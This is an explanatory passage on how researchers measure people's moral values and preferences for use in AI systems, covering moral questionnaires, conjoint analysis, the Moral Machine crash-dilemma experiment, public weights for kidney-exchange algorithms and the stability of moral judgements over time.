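The Morality-as-Cooperation Questionnaire measures each domain with the two types of item used in the first Moral Foundations Questionnaire, relevance and judgement. Over four studies, Curry and colleagues found that the data supported their seven domains but not the five moral foundations. However, they were testing their own theory, and they did so before the Moral Foundations Questionnaire was revised in 2023. *Validation of Morality as Cooperation Questionnaire in Turkey* also notes that the seven-domain model fitted the relevance items well in the original studies, but not the judgement items or the full questionnaire.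 The theory therefore has better support as an account of what people say is morally relevant than of the moral judgements they make.

Curry and colleagues also predict that care and purity will not form coherent domains, because neither belongs to one kind of cooperation. Evidence from the revised foundations questionnaire is mixed. Purity may not be coherent, since three of its six items were only weakly related to the rest. The care items were strongly related, though partly because they nearly repeat one another. Cruelty to a stray dog is also hard to fit into the cooperation theory, because almost everyone condemns it even though the dog is not anyone's partner in cooperation.

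### A dishonest brother

Suppose Anna's brother sells his car without mentioning that it has been in a crash, and the buyer asks Anna whether she knows of any damage. Her mother says Anna ought to keep quiet because he is her brother. In moral foundations theory, this judgement rests on loyalty, because the family is Anna's own group. Morality-as-Cooperation has a separate category for family, so the judgement belongs there rather than under group loyalty.

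The difference affects the mother's scores. Of the six loyalty items in the revised foundations questionnaire, three concern one's country, two one's community and one a sports team. None mentions relatives. The questionnaire's only item about family concerns obedience to parents, and it counts towards authority. If she would lie for her son but cares nothing for her country or sports teams, she gets a low score for loyalty. The cooperation questionnaire could give her a high score for family and a low one for group. A designer who wants a chatbot to advise people about family secrets would learn more from the cooperation scores.

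Tom thinks Anna should tell the buyer. Under Morality-as-Cooperation, cheating is a failure of reciprocity. In the revised foundations theory, Tom's verdict could express proportionality, which includes satisfaction at seeing cheats punished, or care for a buyer who may end up in an unsafe car. Neither theory has a separate category for honesty, so a researcher would have to add a question to find out whether Tom objects to the lie itself, whatever its effects.

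Tom may have several grounds at once. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) found in *MoVa* that moral categories often occur together in texts that people had labelled by moral foundations, Schwartz's values or kinds of cooperation. They also had language models label Reddit comments by foundation. Accuracy on authority rose from 0.21 to 0.43, where 1 is perfect, when a model considered all the foundations together instead of one at a time. The models still made many errors, but the improvement suggests that a label for one ground depends partly on which others are present.

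### Why nobody can measure overall goodness

People's answers about how they judge right and wrong do not show whether they are good people. In *The Prospects and Challenges of Measuring a Person's Overall Moral Goodness*, Sun and Schwitzgebel (2025) consider what it would take to build a "moralometer", an instrument that scores how good a person is overall. They conclude that an accurate one is out of reach.

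Such an instrument can work only if there are general facts about how good people are. Sun and Schwitzgebel assume that some exist, but they allow that standards of generosity may legitimately differ between cultures, and that giving away $100 means something different for a parent who needs it to pay a child's dentist. The instrument must also count the right things as good. Common opinion is an unsafe guide, since slavery was once widely accepted, and moral philosophers disagree with one another. Finally, someone must decide how much weight each quality gets, and there may be no exact answer to whether a stingy but fair person is better than a generous one who plays favourites.

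Finally, a score has to mean the same thing for everyone. If each judge applies her own standards, two judges can rank the same pair of people in opposite orders. Researchers can set the standards themselves, but then the scores may have little to do with morality as respondents understand it. For example, a strictly utilitarian scale, which counts only how much a person adds to everyone's welfare, might rank a man who gives a tenth of his income to effective charities but is horrible to his family above a devoted father who gives nothing.

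Even with agreed standards, each method of measurement has its own problem:

- **Self-report.** People know their own motives best but have the most reason to flatter themselves. In one study, job applicants scored 0.86 standard deviations higher on fairness than volunteers in ordinary research. On a bell curve, this puts the average applicant above about 80% of the volunteers. Better people may also judge themselves more harshly, which could reverse the ranking. Sun and Schwitzgebel cite prisoners who rated themselves above the average member of the community on every prosocial trait except obeying the law. This makes a reversal plausible but does not show one, because people outside prison may flatter themselves just as much.
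- **Informants.** Friends and colleagues see only part of a person's life, and those who know it best usually like the person. Their ratings tend to be even more favourable than self-ratings.
- **Behaviour.** Actions are harder to fake, but their motives are often unclear. When online workers kept a bonus instead of donating it, 47% gave financial need as the main reason, so keeping the money was weak evidence of selfishness. Acts that reveal a lot, such as donating a kidney, are too rare to separate ordinary people, and researchers can't easily observe tax fraud or affairs.
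- **Biology.** Genes, brain scans and hormone levels are too indirect or too noisy to support conclusions about one person's morality.

Sun and Schwitzgebel do not deny that Stalin was worse than Martin Luther King, but for the many people in between, they expect scores to have at best a small to medium correlation with real goodness. Nobody can check this estimate without a better measure of goodness. At a correlation of 0.3, as in the earlier example of values and behaviour, about two in five people with above-average scores would be morally worse than average.

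Psychologists measure well-being even though it is also broad and contested, which poses a difficulty for this argument. Sun and Schwitzgebel reply that questionnaires based on rival theories of well-being tend to give similar results. Whether moral measures would also converge is partly an empirical question. If compassion, honesty and fairness turned out to be strongly correlated, the choice of how to weight them would matter much less.

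Another objection is that employers and voters already judge character all the time, so a mediocre instrument might still improve on their guesses. Sun and Schwitzgebel answer that people would trust a scientific score too much, and that its mistakes would affect a person everywhere the score was used. If one employer misjudges an applicant, the applicant can try another, but that does not help if both use the same test. Their answer seems right for decisions about individuals. Comparisons between groups are less risky because random errors largely cancel out, although shared biases do not.

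Narrower measures avoid some of these problems. To study whether a philosophy class leads students to eat less meat, researchers need only a record of the students' meals. They don't have to decide how much eating meat matters compared with honesty or loyalty. Compassion is harder to measure than meals, but people agree more about what compassion involves than about what makes someone good overall.

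### What people think is moral and how moral they are

Sun and Schwitzgebel list the revised foundations questionnaire among the measures of moral values, which do not necessarily reflect how good a person is. In one part of Atari and colleagues' last study, for example, people with high purity scores also tended to score high on a questionnaire for psychopathic traits, with a correlation of 0.43. The correlation was 0.32 for equality, and only care had a clearly negative one, at −0.30. Each such sample had only about 235 people, and both scores were self-reports, so the exact figures deserve little weight. Still, a company that used these scales to recruit "highly moral" people to rate its chatbot's replies could easily choose the wrong people.

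Self-report is a much better source for learning what people think, since a person can truthfully report a standard he fails to meet, like the man in the previous section who seldom visits his mother. A woman who buys steak every week may honestly tell a researcher that eating meat is wrong. But the designer of a recipe app could not learn from her answer how much expense or inconvenience she thinks a person should accept to spare an animal.

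## Moral weights inferred from choices between cases

Few people have a figure in mind for how much more they ought to pay to spare an animal. The woman who buys steak would find it easier to say which of two dinners she ought to cook, a lentil curry that takes 50 minutes or a steak that takes 10. If she answered many such questions with different prices, times and ingredients, the designer of the recipe app could work out how much weight she gives each feature. Researchers call this method conjoint analysis.

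### From choices to weights

The researcher first picks the features to study, such as a patient's age and number of dependants, and a few levels for each. A computer combines the levels at random into cases and shows them in pairs, and the respondent picks one case from each pair. Random combination matters because features are often correlated in real life. Old patients are often sicker than young ones, so someone who keeps choosing the young may be choosing them for their health. If the computer varies age and health independently, the researcher can estimate the effect of each separately.

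The logistic choice model estimates weights from the answers. It is the Bradley–Terry model from the first section, except that a case's score is the sum of its features, each multiplied by its weight. Suppose two patients need the same kidney, and the weights are 0.10 per year of life gained and 0.4 per dependant. Patient A would gain 20 years and has no dependants, while Patient B would gain 10 years and has one dependant.

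- score of A: 0.10 × 20 + 0.4 × 0 = 2.0
- score of B: 0.10 × 10 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.4
- P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(1.4 − 2.0)) ≈ 0.65

Researchers use a program to search for the weights that make the recorded choices most probable. In the simplest case, two patients differ only in that one has a dependant, and the weight can be calculated without a search. If 60 of 100 people choose the patient with the dependant, the weight of a dependant is ln(60/40), or about 0.4.

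Dividing one weight by another gives an exchange rate, which here is four years of life for one dependant. The size of the weights also depends on how consistently people choose. If both weights doubled, the exchange rate would still be four years, but A's chance of being chosen would rise from 65% to 77%. Small weights may therefore mean that people care little about the features, or that they answered carelessly.

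Many researchers report a simpler figure, the average marginal component effect. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) defines it as the change in the probability that people choose a case when one feature changes and the others stay fixed, averaged over all combinations of the others. The figure depends partly on the mix of cases the researcher chose. Suppose having a dependant raises a patient's chance of being chosen by 30 percentage points at age 40 and by nothing at age 75. The average effect is 15 points if half the patients in the experiment are 40 and the rest are 75, but 24 points if four in five are 40. An average near zero also does not show that a feature has little influence, because the feature may help in some combinations and hurt in others, as *Using Machine Learning to Test Causal Hypotheses in Conjoint Analysis* (2022) points out.

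### Forty million decisions about crashes

The largest experiment of this kind is the Moral Machine, a website that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and elsewhere opened in June 2016. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports the results. Users see a self-driving car that cannot avoid a fatal crash. It will kill one group if it stays on course and another if it swerves. Each group has one to five characters from a cast of 20, which includes a baby, a doctor, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat. Users answer the question "What should the self-driving car do?" by clicking on one of the two outcomes.

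A session has 13 dilemmas, one of them entirely random. The table lists the nine features from the strongest average effect to the weakest.

| Feature | Side that users spared more often | How the site varied it |
|---|---|---|
| Species | Humans over pets | Two dilemmas per session |
| Number | More characters over fewer | Two dilemmas per session |
| Age | Young over elderly | Two dilemmas per session |
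| Law | Pedestrians crossing legally over jaywalkers | At random in every dilemma |
| Social status | Higher over lower | Two dilemmas per session |
| Fitness | Fit over large | Two dilemmas per session |
| Gender | Women over men | Two dilemmas per session |
| Place | Pedestrians over passengers | At random in every dilemma |
| Intervention | Staying on course over swerving | At random in every dilemma |

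Awad and colleagues translated the site from English into nine other languages and let it spread online instead of recruiting participants. Users could share a summary of each session on social media, which helped the site spread. By December 2017, 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories had made 39.61 million decisions.

For age, the average effect was 0.49, meaning that in a dilemma between young and elderly characters, users spared the young about three times out of four. Users most favored the baby, the girl, the boy and the pregnant woman, and ranked the criminal between the dog and the cat. Nearly half a million users also answered questions about their age, education, gender, income, politics and religion. None of these characteristics reversed any of the nine preferences. For example, both men and women spared female characters more often, though the preference was stronger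 among women.

To compare countries, Awad and colleagues took the 130 with at least 100 respondents, calculated the nine effects for each, and had a program group the countries whose effects were most alike. It found three clusters:

- **Western:** North America and much of Europe.
- **Eastern:** Japan, Taiwan and other East Asian countries, along with Islamic countries such as Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia.
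- **Southern:** Central and South America, together with France and some places that France has governed or influenced.

The preferences for the young and for people of higher status were much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. Southern countries also strongly favoured women and fit people, and had a weaker preference for humans over pets than the other clusters. All three clusters had about the same weak preference for pedestrians and the same moderate preference for people who obey the law. The clusters largely match cultural groupings from earlier surveys, so they are unlikely to be accidents of the game. Estimates for single countries are less certain. The smallest national sample had 101 respondents, and if each of them played one session, that country's age effect is based on about 200 dilemmas and could easily be off by 0.1.

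The project's website rescales the countries' results so that the weakest preference for each feature becomes 0 and the strongest 1. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) uses these scores to judge whether robots that run on language models suit particular countries. For sparing more people, the United States scores 0.68, Mexico 0.53, China 0.21 and Japan 0.00. Japan's zero means that its users had the weakest preference of any ranked country, not that they were indifferent to whether one person died or five. A designer who read it as indifference would build a system that few Japanese users wanted.

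### The missing option

A Moral Machine user who thinks a car should ignore gender still has to choose whether it kills the man or the woman. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argue that this forced choice hides a wish for equal treatment. They randomly divided 2,352 people from the United States and Britain into two groups. The samples roughly matched the two countries' populations in age, gender and ethnicity. The first group answered questions such as whether cars should kill men to save women or kill women to save men. The second group could also choose to treat the lives of both equally.

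The first group's answers closely matched the Moral Machine's, with 87.7% choosing to save women. In the second group, 97.9% chose to treat men and women equally. About 80% wanted cars to treat children and elderly people equally, and equal treatment was the most popular answer for every feature except the number of lives.

The third option did not mention killing, which may have made it more attractive. In a second study, with 843 Americans, Bigman and Gray therefore reworded it to say that the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still chose it for gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%), but 53.1% preferred to spare people who obey the law over those who break it. In a third study, 89.9% of 993 Americans chose a car that considered only features of the situation, such as the number of people and whether the car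 would have to swerve, over one that also considered age, gender and status.

Bigman and Gray also imagine a version of the Moral Machine that made people choose between black and white pedestrians. The totals might have revealed a racial bias, but nobody would conclude that the public wants racist cars. Bigman and Gray think the same reasoning applies to age, gender and status.

In a reply that *Nature* published alongside Bigman and Gray's comment, Awad and colleagues first point out that each dilemma varied at least two features, so a user who wanted cars to ignore age could decide on another feature. If millions had done so, the age effect would have vanished. This is true, but it also means that the size of the effect limits how many users could have ignored age. If 80% had, the effect could not have exceeded 0.20, even if all the others had always spared the young. The actual effect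 was 0.49. So either Moral Machine users differ greatly from Bigman and Gray's respondents, or many people who want equal treatment fall back on age when they have to choose. The second explanation seems likely, since Bigman and Gray's first group gave much the same answers as the Moral Machine's users.

In their reply, Awad and colleagues also object that "treat equally" sounds kind, though the same policy could be worded as "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". They note that support for equality fell by 16 percentage points or more on half the questions when Bigman and Gray changed the wording for their second study. The second study's respondents came from a different online panel, however, so the wording may not explain the whole drop.

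Their best evidence is unpublished data from the Moral Machine itself. After a session, users could open a page with nine sliders, one for each feature, and set how much each feature should matter. The midpoint stood for equal treatment. Each slider started at an estimate based on the user's own choices, and more than 99% of the people who saw the page moved at least one, which gave 585,531 sets of answers. For gender, fitness, swerving, and passengers against pedestrians, which all had weak effects in the dilemmas, the most common setting was equal treatment. For species, number, age and obeying the law, most users stayed on the side they had favoured in the dilemmas. Only social status showed a clear conflict, because users had spared people of higher status more often in the dilemmas but most commonly set the slider to equal treatment.

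The two sides therefore agree about gender, fitness and status, and a designer can be fairly confident that most people don't want a car to consider these traits. They disagree about age. People who lean slightly towards children can show this on a slider, but may well choose equality when given three options. The sliders also started from forced choices that users had just made, which could have pulled the answers towards those choices.

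"Equal" also needs a definition. *When Machines Join the Moral Circle* (2025), which studied groups discussing a similar dilemma, described its option to treat all lives equally as randomisation. Bigman and Gray suggest that a car could be unable to detect age and gender. If a car is heading for an old man and could swerve into a child, picking at random kills the child half the time, while ignoring age and always staying on course never does. Respondents who ticked "treat equally" may have had either in mind.

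### Who played and what they were told

The Moral Machine's users were volunteers. Of those who gave their details, only 27% were women, most had been to college, and most were in their twenties or thirties. Because the users made so many decisions, the standard error of the age effect is just 0.0008, but this figure covers only random sampling error. It does not account for self-selection, and people who enjoy a game about fatal crashes may think differently from those who would not play it.

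Awad and colleagues checked whether their sample skewed the results by reweighting their American users to match census data on age, gender, income and education. The direction and order of the effects stayed the same, except for the weak preference between passengers and pedestrians. This is partly reassuring, but reweighting cannot correct for unrecorded differences. The researchers warn policymakers not to treat the results as definitive evidence of what societies prefer.

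Some answers may not have been sincere. In *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019) found a dilemma in which more than 99% of 649 responses were to kill four people to save a dog and three cats. They treat this result as noise because users chose the opposite in similar dilemmas. Chance could hardly produce such a lopsided result, so perhaps somebody was playing for fun or the data contained an error.

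The dilemmas also left out uncertainty, such as whether the figure ahead was a child or whether the child would die. Awad and colleagues concede that this is technologically unrealistic but say they needed it to keep the experiment manageable. A real car might have to choose between a 10% risk of death for each of three people and a 30% risk for one. The expected number of deaths is 0.3 either way, but many people would think it unfair to put the whole risk on one person, and others would disagree. The Moral Machine's weights cannot settle this because users never chose between uncertain outcomes. The weights also don't cover ordinary driving, where a car constantly distributes small risks, for example through how much room it leaves a cyclist when a lorry is coming the other way.

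### Public weights in a kidney exchange

Some people who need a kidney have a friend or relative who is willing to donate one but is medically incompatible. A kidney exchange lets these patients swap donors. In the simplest swap, Maria's husband gives a kidney to Paul, and Paul's sister gives one to Maria. With many pairs, there are too many possible swaps to compare by hand, so an algorithm looks for the best set. Committees often choose the weights that determine which patients the algorithm favours, and they tend to do so ad hoc. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, tested whether the public could supply the weights instead.

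Freedman and colleagues first asked 100 online workers to name four features that a kidney policy morally ought to consider and four that it ought not to. Workers named age as a feature to consider 80 times, health behaviour such as diet and drug use 53 times, general health 44 times, and having dependants 18 times. Age had an advantage because the instructions gave it as an example. Far fewer people named any of these as features to ignore. The researchers kept the top three features and gave each two levels. Patients were 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before their diagnosis, and had either no other major health problem or skin cancer in remission.

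These levels make eight possible patients and 28 possible pairs. Another 289 online workers saw all 28 pairs and chose who should get the kidney in each, making 8,092 choices. Freedman and colleagues then gave each patient a Bradley–Terry score, with the most popular patient set at 1. In this version of the formula, workers choose a patient with score p over one with score q with probability p / (p + q).

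| Patient | Share of comparisons won | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 30, drinks rarely, no cancer | 94% | 1.000 |
| 30, drinks rarely, cancer | 77% | 0.236 |
| 30, drinks heavily, no cancer | 63% | 0.103 |
| 70, drinks rarely, no cancer | 56% | 0.070 |
| 30, drinks heavily, cancer | 44% | 0.036 |
| 70, drinks rarely, cancer | 36% | 0.024 |
| 70, drinks heavily, no cancer | 24% | 0.011 |
| 70, drinks heavily, cancer | 6% | 0.003 |

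Age counted most, but drinking habits and health together could outweigh it. The model predicts that 66% of people would choose a healthy 70-year-old who rarely drinks over a 30-year-old who drinks heavily and has had cancer.

The first patient's score is more than four times the second's, which means about 81% of people would choose the first. Freedman and colleagues stress that this does not make saving the first patient four times as important. If 99% of people would save two strangers rather than one, the same formula would give the pair a score 99 times as high, though hardly anyone thinks two lives are worth 99 times as much as one.

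For this reason, Freedman and colleagues used the scores only to break ties. Their algorithm first finds the largest number of patients who can get a kidney. Among the solutions that reach this number, it then picks the one with the highest total score. Suppose either of two patients could swap with a third pair, but not both. Either swap saves two people, so the scores determine which one happens. The algorithm never uses the scores to choose between saving two people and saving three, because the survey included no such choice. Without this restriction, one patient from the top row would outweigh four from the second row, whose scores add up to only 0.94.

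The researchers compared this algorithm with the ordinary one, which breaks ties arbitrarily, in 20 simulations of five years each. Both found kidneys for about 62% of pairs. The ordinary algorithm treated the eight kinds of patient alike, while the new one matched patients from the top row nearly twice as often as those from the bottom row. Almost all the change fell on pairs who are hard to match because the patient has blood type O or the donor has type AB. Some of these patients gained a good chance of a transplant, and others lost theirs.

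Freedman and colleagues also replaced the scores with nearly equal numbers in the same order, from 1 down to 0.993, and the results barely changed. So for breaking ties, a designer needs to get the public's order of priority right, but the exact weights matter little. This would not hold for a system that trades the number of transplants against who receives them.

The study was a proof of concept, and its authors do not recommend using these weights in a hospital. Online workers may not represent the public, the hypothetical patients were all aged 30 or 70, and respondents had no expert to tell them the outlook for someone with skin cancer in remission. The first survey excluded features that people reject, such as race. But an accepted feature can still be a proxy for a rejected one, for example if heavy drinking is more common in one group than in another.

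### What a weight stands for

The weight on heavy drinking could have at least two sources. Some respondents may have thought drinkers were partly to blame for their illness, and others that a drinker's new kidney would not last as long. Their choices in the survey look the same, but the two groups would disagree about a heavy drinker whose new kidney was certain to last. An algorithm built on the weight would penalise that patient too, which only the first group would want.

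People may not add up features at all. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 Americans about how they would allocate kidneys. Ten used cut-offs or otherwise gave a feature influence that was not proportional to its value. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (2025) simulates people who decide by such rules, including one who counts how many features favour each patient. In the interviews, four people changed their opinions and six were unsure of some judgements. Later studies have put the same kidney choices to people more than once to see whether their answers last.

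Suppose Tom, the lawyer from the previous section, thinks it matters whether a patient has any dependants but not how many. He would toss a coin to choose between a parent of four and a parent of one who are otherwise alike. A model that gives him a weight of 0.4 per dependant predicts that he would choose the parent of four 77% of the time.

Adding up features also failed in some Moral Machine dilemmas. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling*, fitted the logistic model to more than 12 million decisions. With a weight for each character and penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally, it predicted 76.3% of choices correctly. A neural network, which can learn almost any pattern, reached 77.4%, so the simple model did well overall. But when a car was heading for a pregnant woman who was crossing illegally, and could swerve into a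 cat that was crossing legally, the model predicted that 41% of users would save the woman, and 78% did. The model had counted both the swerve and her illegal crossing against saving her, while most users seem to have thought that a person comes before a cat, regardless of who is crossing legally. Overall accuracy would not have shown where the model failed, so the researchers looked at its errors. They then added terms for the kind of dilemma, such as humans against animals or old against young, which raised accuracy to 77.1%.

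Pooling many people's choices can produce weights that describe none of them. If half the respondents always save the patient with more years to gain and the other half always save the one with more dependants, the pooled model describes a public that balances the two. *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (2018) estimates weights for each person instead. Thirteen dilemmas provide little information about one user's weights, so the model starts from what is typical of the user's group and adjusts as that user makes choices. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) combines such individual models by a vote.

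The weights are still useful, because they can predict fairly well what people will choose in cases like those in the experiment, and they reveal trade-offs that people find hard to put into words. But a weight summarises choices, and the people who made them may not accept it as a principle. This matters when researchers use the weights as a target. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) measures how well language models align with human preferences by comparing the models' nine average effects with those of the Moral Machine's users. To get a perfect score, a model would have to favour people of higher social status, although the users most often chose equal treatment on the sliders.

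## Whether the answers hold across time, wording and situation

Suppose a survey asks Tom which of two patients should get a kidney. On Monday he chooses the patient who would gain 10 years of life and supports an elderly parent. On Thursday he sees the same pair again and chooses the other patient, who would gain 20 years but supports nobody. If the survey had ended on Monday, nobody would have known that his answer would change, and an algorithm trained on his answers would have treated Monday's choice as his view.

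A survey that asks each question once relies on Tom having a settled view of how much dependants matter compared with years of life, and on his answer reporting that view. Psychologists can test this by asking the same people again later. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) points out that researchers who collect moral views for AI systems almost never repeat their questions in this way.

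### The same patients in ten sessions

Boerstler and colleagues recruited 30 online workers for one study and 82 for another, mostly in the United States. Participants chose between pairs of kidney patients in ten sessions over two weeks, with 60 pairs in each session. Most pairs were random, but six appeared in every session, and twice per session in the larger study. To make these pairs harder to recognise, the researchers swapped the patients' left and right positions and reordered the features between showings, but kept the wording the same.

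Three of the six pairs were meant to be easy. In one, Patient A would gain 20 years, has two elderly dependants and has waited five years, while Patient B would gain 5 years, has no dependants and has waited three. More than 99% of answers favoured A. The other three pairs were meant to divide people. One of these, Tom's pair, split the answers 53 to 47.

The researchers measured a person's stability as the share of showings in which she made her more common choice of patient. Someone who picked A in 8 of 10 showings is 80% stable. The score cannot fall below 50%, because someone who picked A in only 3 of 10 showings picked B in the other 7 and is therefore 70% stable. Even someone who tossed a coin at each of 20 showings would score about 59% on average, since one patient would usually be chosen more often by chance. High scores also make people's answers look more consistent than they are.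 If a person chooses A 86% of the time, the probability that two of her answers picked at random will differ is 2 × 0.86 × 0.14, or about 24%.

On the easy pairs, stability was about 99% in both studies. On the three hard pairs in the larger study, it was 85.8%, 86.4% and 87.9%. In the smaller study, only one of the pairs meant to be hard divided people, and stability on it was 89.7%. Boerstler and colleagues summarize this as people changing their answers to controversial cases around 10–18% of the time, though these averages work out at 10–14%. Some people were perfectly stable on the hard pairs while others were 50% stable, and only 5 of 52 never changed an answer to any of the six pairs.

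The 52 participants are those of the 82 recruits who gave at least 300 of the 600 answers, and the smaller study kept 19 of its 30 by the same rule. People who stay that long are probably more conscientious than those who leave, and some will have remembered their earlier choices. Both would make answers look more stable than they are in an ordinary survey. Boredom after hundreds of choices about patients could have the opposite effect. The results roughly match those for another kind of case. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) asked people three times, 6–8 days apart, about dilemmas in which someone can sacrifice some people to save others. According to Boerstler and colleagues, 8–20% of participants changed their answer about whether the person should do it.

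### Hard cases and slow answers

Carelessness, the simplest explanation for the inconsistent answers, fits the data badly. Stability in the larger study was 93.1% over all six pairs, and excluding every answer given in under three, six or nine seconds did not improve it. People were also asked to confirm each choice, and they went back in fewer than 2% of cases. They took longer when they departed from their usual choice, averaging 13.7 seconds on Tom's pair, compared with 9.1 seconds for a usual answer.

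The number of differences between the patients did not explain much either, since one of the easy pairs differed in all five features, just as the hard ones did. It mattered more how close the person considered the two patients to be. Boerstler and colleagues used the choice model from the previous section to estimate each person's weights and calculate the gap between the two patients' scores. On the hard pairs, larger gaps went with more stable answers (a correlation of 0.43). Part of this is built in, because the researchers estimated the weights partly from the same repeated answers, and when a person splits those evenly between the two patients, the estimated scores end up closer together. Even so, close calls are likely to be less stable.

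This is a problem for estimating weights, because close calls are the most informative. If Tom prefers a patient who is better off on every count, researchers learn nothing about how he weighs dependants against years of life. To find the point at which he would switch, they need pairs near that point, where he is most likely to give a different answer next week.

Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for all possible pairs of patients. In the larger study, models from two sessions of the same person agreed on 80% of pairs on average, and models of two different people agreed on 73%. The researchers call the small difference surprising, but the two figures are not directly comparable. Each session's model was fitted to at most 60 answers, while the models of different people were fitted to all of each person's sessions,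 up to 600 answers. The researchers also simulated people who always apply one fixed rule, and models from two sessions of the same simulated person agreed on only 89% of pairs. So more than half of the disagreement between a person's sessions would have arisen even if everyone had been perfectly consistent.

### Changing one's mind while explaining it

A record of clicks does not show what people are thinking when they change their answers. In the kidney allocation interviews described in the previous section, Keswani and colleagues asked people to reason aloud. They gave all 20 participants two pairs of patients on which many of Boerstler and colleagues' participants had changed their answers. Opinion was again divided, with 14 choosing Patient A in one pair and 12 in the other.

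Four people changed their minds about whether a feature matters. One had said that the hours a patient could work after the transplant should be irrelevant, but when looking at two actual patients, began to treat working hours as a sign of the patient's future quality of life. Two others reversed their views on dependants when the interviewer asked for their reasons.

Some participants followed no rule that the researchers could identify. One tried to give each patient points and was stuck when the totals came out equal. Two gave reasons that did not seem consistent from one pair to the next, although the researchers say they may have missed something in a short conversation. Four people wanted more information and said it might change their decision, which suggests that answers can also vary with the details people imagine. If Tom imagines small children on Monday and grown-up ones on Thursday,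 he may choose differently even if his principles haven't changed.

Most participants liked the idea of giving each feature a weight and adding up the results, and several said they had been trying to do this. But when the interviewers asked for the weights, participants could say only which features counted more, not by how much. A fitted model still gives exact weights, which may be more precise than anything in the person's mind. Each person was interviewed only once, so the study cannot show whether the new opinions lasted.

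### From the questionnaire to the situation

A person could give the same answers every week, yet those answers might not predict her judgement in a new situation. Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* using Re3Culture, a dataset they collected in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. They report more than 700 participants, though their detailed count comes to 924, with 342 in Singapore, 210 in China, and 186 each in Japan and South Korea.

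The researchers checked that participants belonged to the relevant culture by asking about nationality, ethnicity, residence, language, family background and the culture they identified with. From those eligible, they chose people of different ages and genders, from different regions in China, Japan and South Korea and different ethnic groups in Singapore. They do not claim that the samples represent national populations. Local annotation firms recruited the participants, who all had to be at least somewhat familiar with language models, which must have excluded many older people.

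Each participant filled in a 21-portrait version of Schwartz's questionnaire, which covers his original ten values. The participants then picked realistic questions that they considered important and distinctive for their culture, such as whether a person should stay in the background and avoid the spotlight. For each question, they selected the relevant values from a list, adding their own if they wished, then ranked the values and wrote an answer. They did this 6,402 times in total.

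To compare the two kinds of evidence, Yao and colleagues had a language model assign every selected value to one of Schwartz's ten values. They then checked whether the value a person ranked first in a situation also scored higher on her questionnaire than the others she had selected. It did about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A person's own questionnaire profile predicted her rankings better than the profiles of people with very different values did, so the questionnaire had some predictive power, but not much.

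The 53% figure may understate what questionnaires can do. With 21 portraits for ten values, most scores depend on only two answers, and short scales are noisy. The test also left out every value that the participant had considered irrelevant, so it didn't measure how well questionnaires predict which values a person will find relevant. Anna's questionnaire might predict quite well that she will think of benevolence and security when her elderly father insists on driving, but not which of the two she will put first. The language model also had to fit every value into one of ten categories, even "being genuine rather than performing", which has no obvious place among them. Still, a designer who plans to base a chatbot's advice on users' questionnaire scores should expect to do little better than chance at predicting which relevant value comes first.

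The ranking of values also varied with the topic. On questions about law, rights and justice, conformity had 0.20 of the total weight and self-direction had 0.15. On questions about personal life choices, self-direction had 0.36 and conformity had 0.12. These differences don't show that people's values changed between questions, because conformity is more relevant to obeying the law than to changing careers, and each question came with its own list of values to select from. Rankings were most alike among people of the same culture answering on the same topic. It is therefore safer to apply a measured priority to similar situations than to distant ones, though a designer should check it even in similar situations.

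### What an answer or a preference leaves out

Inferring people's values from their answers is no easier. Yao and colleagues looked for pairs of participants who gave nearly the same answer but ranked different values. For example, two people in Singapore considered whether neighbours should press one another to set the air conditioning to 25°C during a heatwave. Both said that this was a personal choice, but one prioritised informing people with facts and using resources wisely, while the other prioritised people's freedom to choose how they live. If a power cut were imminent, the first might well accept some pressure and the second might not. A designer who had recorded only their answers would expect them to agree in that situation too. Yao and colleagues offer such pairs as illustrations and do not estimate how common they are.

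Choices between chatbot replies, which developers use to train reward models, reveal even less. To see what lies behind them, Yao and colleagues used PRISM, an existing dataset in which people from many countries talked to language models and rated the replies. They selected 200 users who had discussed values or controversial subjects and had a language model classify the reasons these users gave for their ratings. Helpfulness came up in 55.7% of conversations, factual content in 29.5% and fluency in 17.4%. Only 11.4% mentioned agreement with the user's own values. (A user could give several reasons.)

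If values usually decided which reply people preferred, people should mention them more often when the two replies express very different values. The share was 5.7% in the quarter of conversations where the replies were closest in values and 10.4% in the quarter where they were furthest apart, but it was highest in between. These figures count only the reasons people wrote down. A user may call a reply helpful partly because it suits her values, so 11.4% probably underestimates how often values play a part. Still, a developer cannot assume that a user preferred the reply whose values she shares, even in conversations about values.

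Yao and colleagues recommend asking people directly to rank the values behind their answers. A language model judged that participants' written answers fitted their rankings in 95.3% of cases, but the instructions made a high rate likely by telling participants to let the ranking guide the answer. When the researchers swapped the top two values, the model still judged that the answers fitted in 84.5% of cases, so most answers were apparently compatible with either order.

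### A change of wording

Boerstler and colleagues reordered the features but never rephrased the question, so their results don't show whether wording affects the answers. The best evidence so far comes from the dispute over the Moral Machine, where support for equal treatment depended on whether it was available as an option, and perhaps on the wording too.

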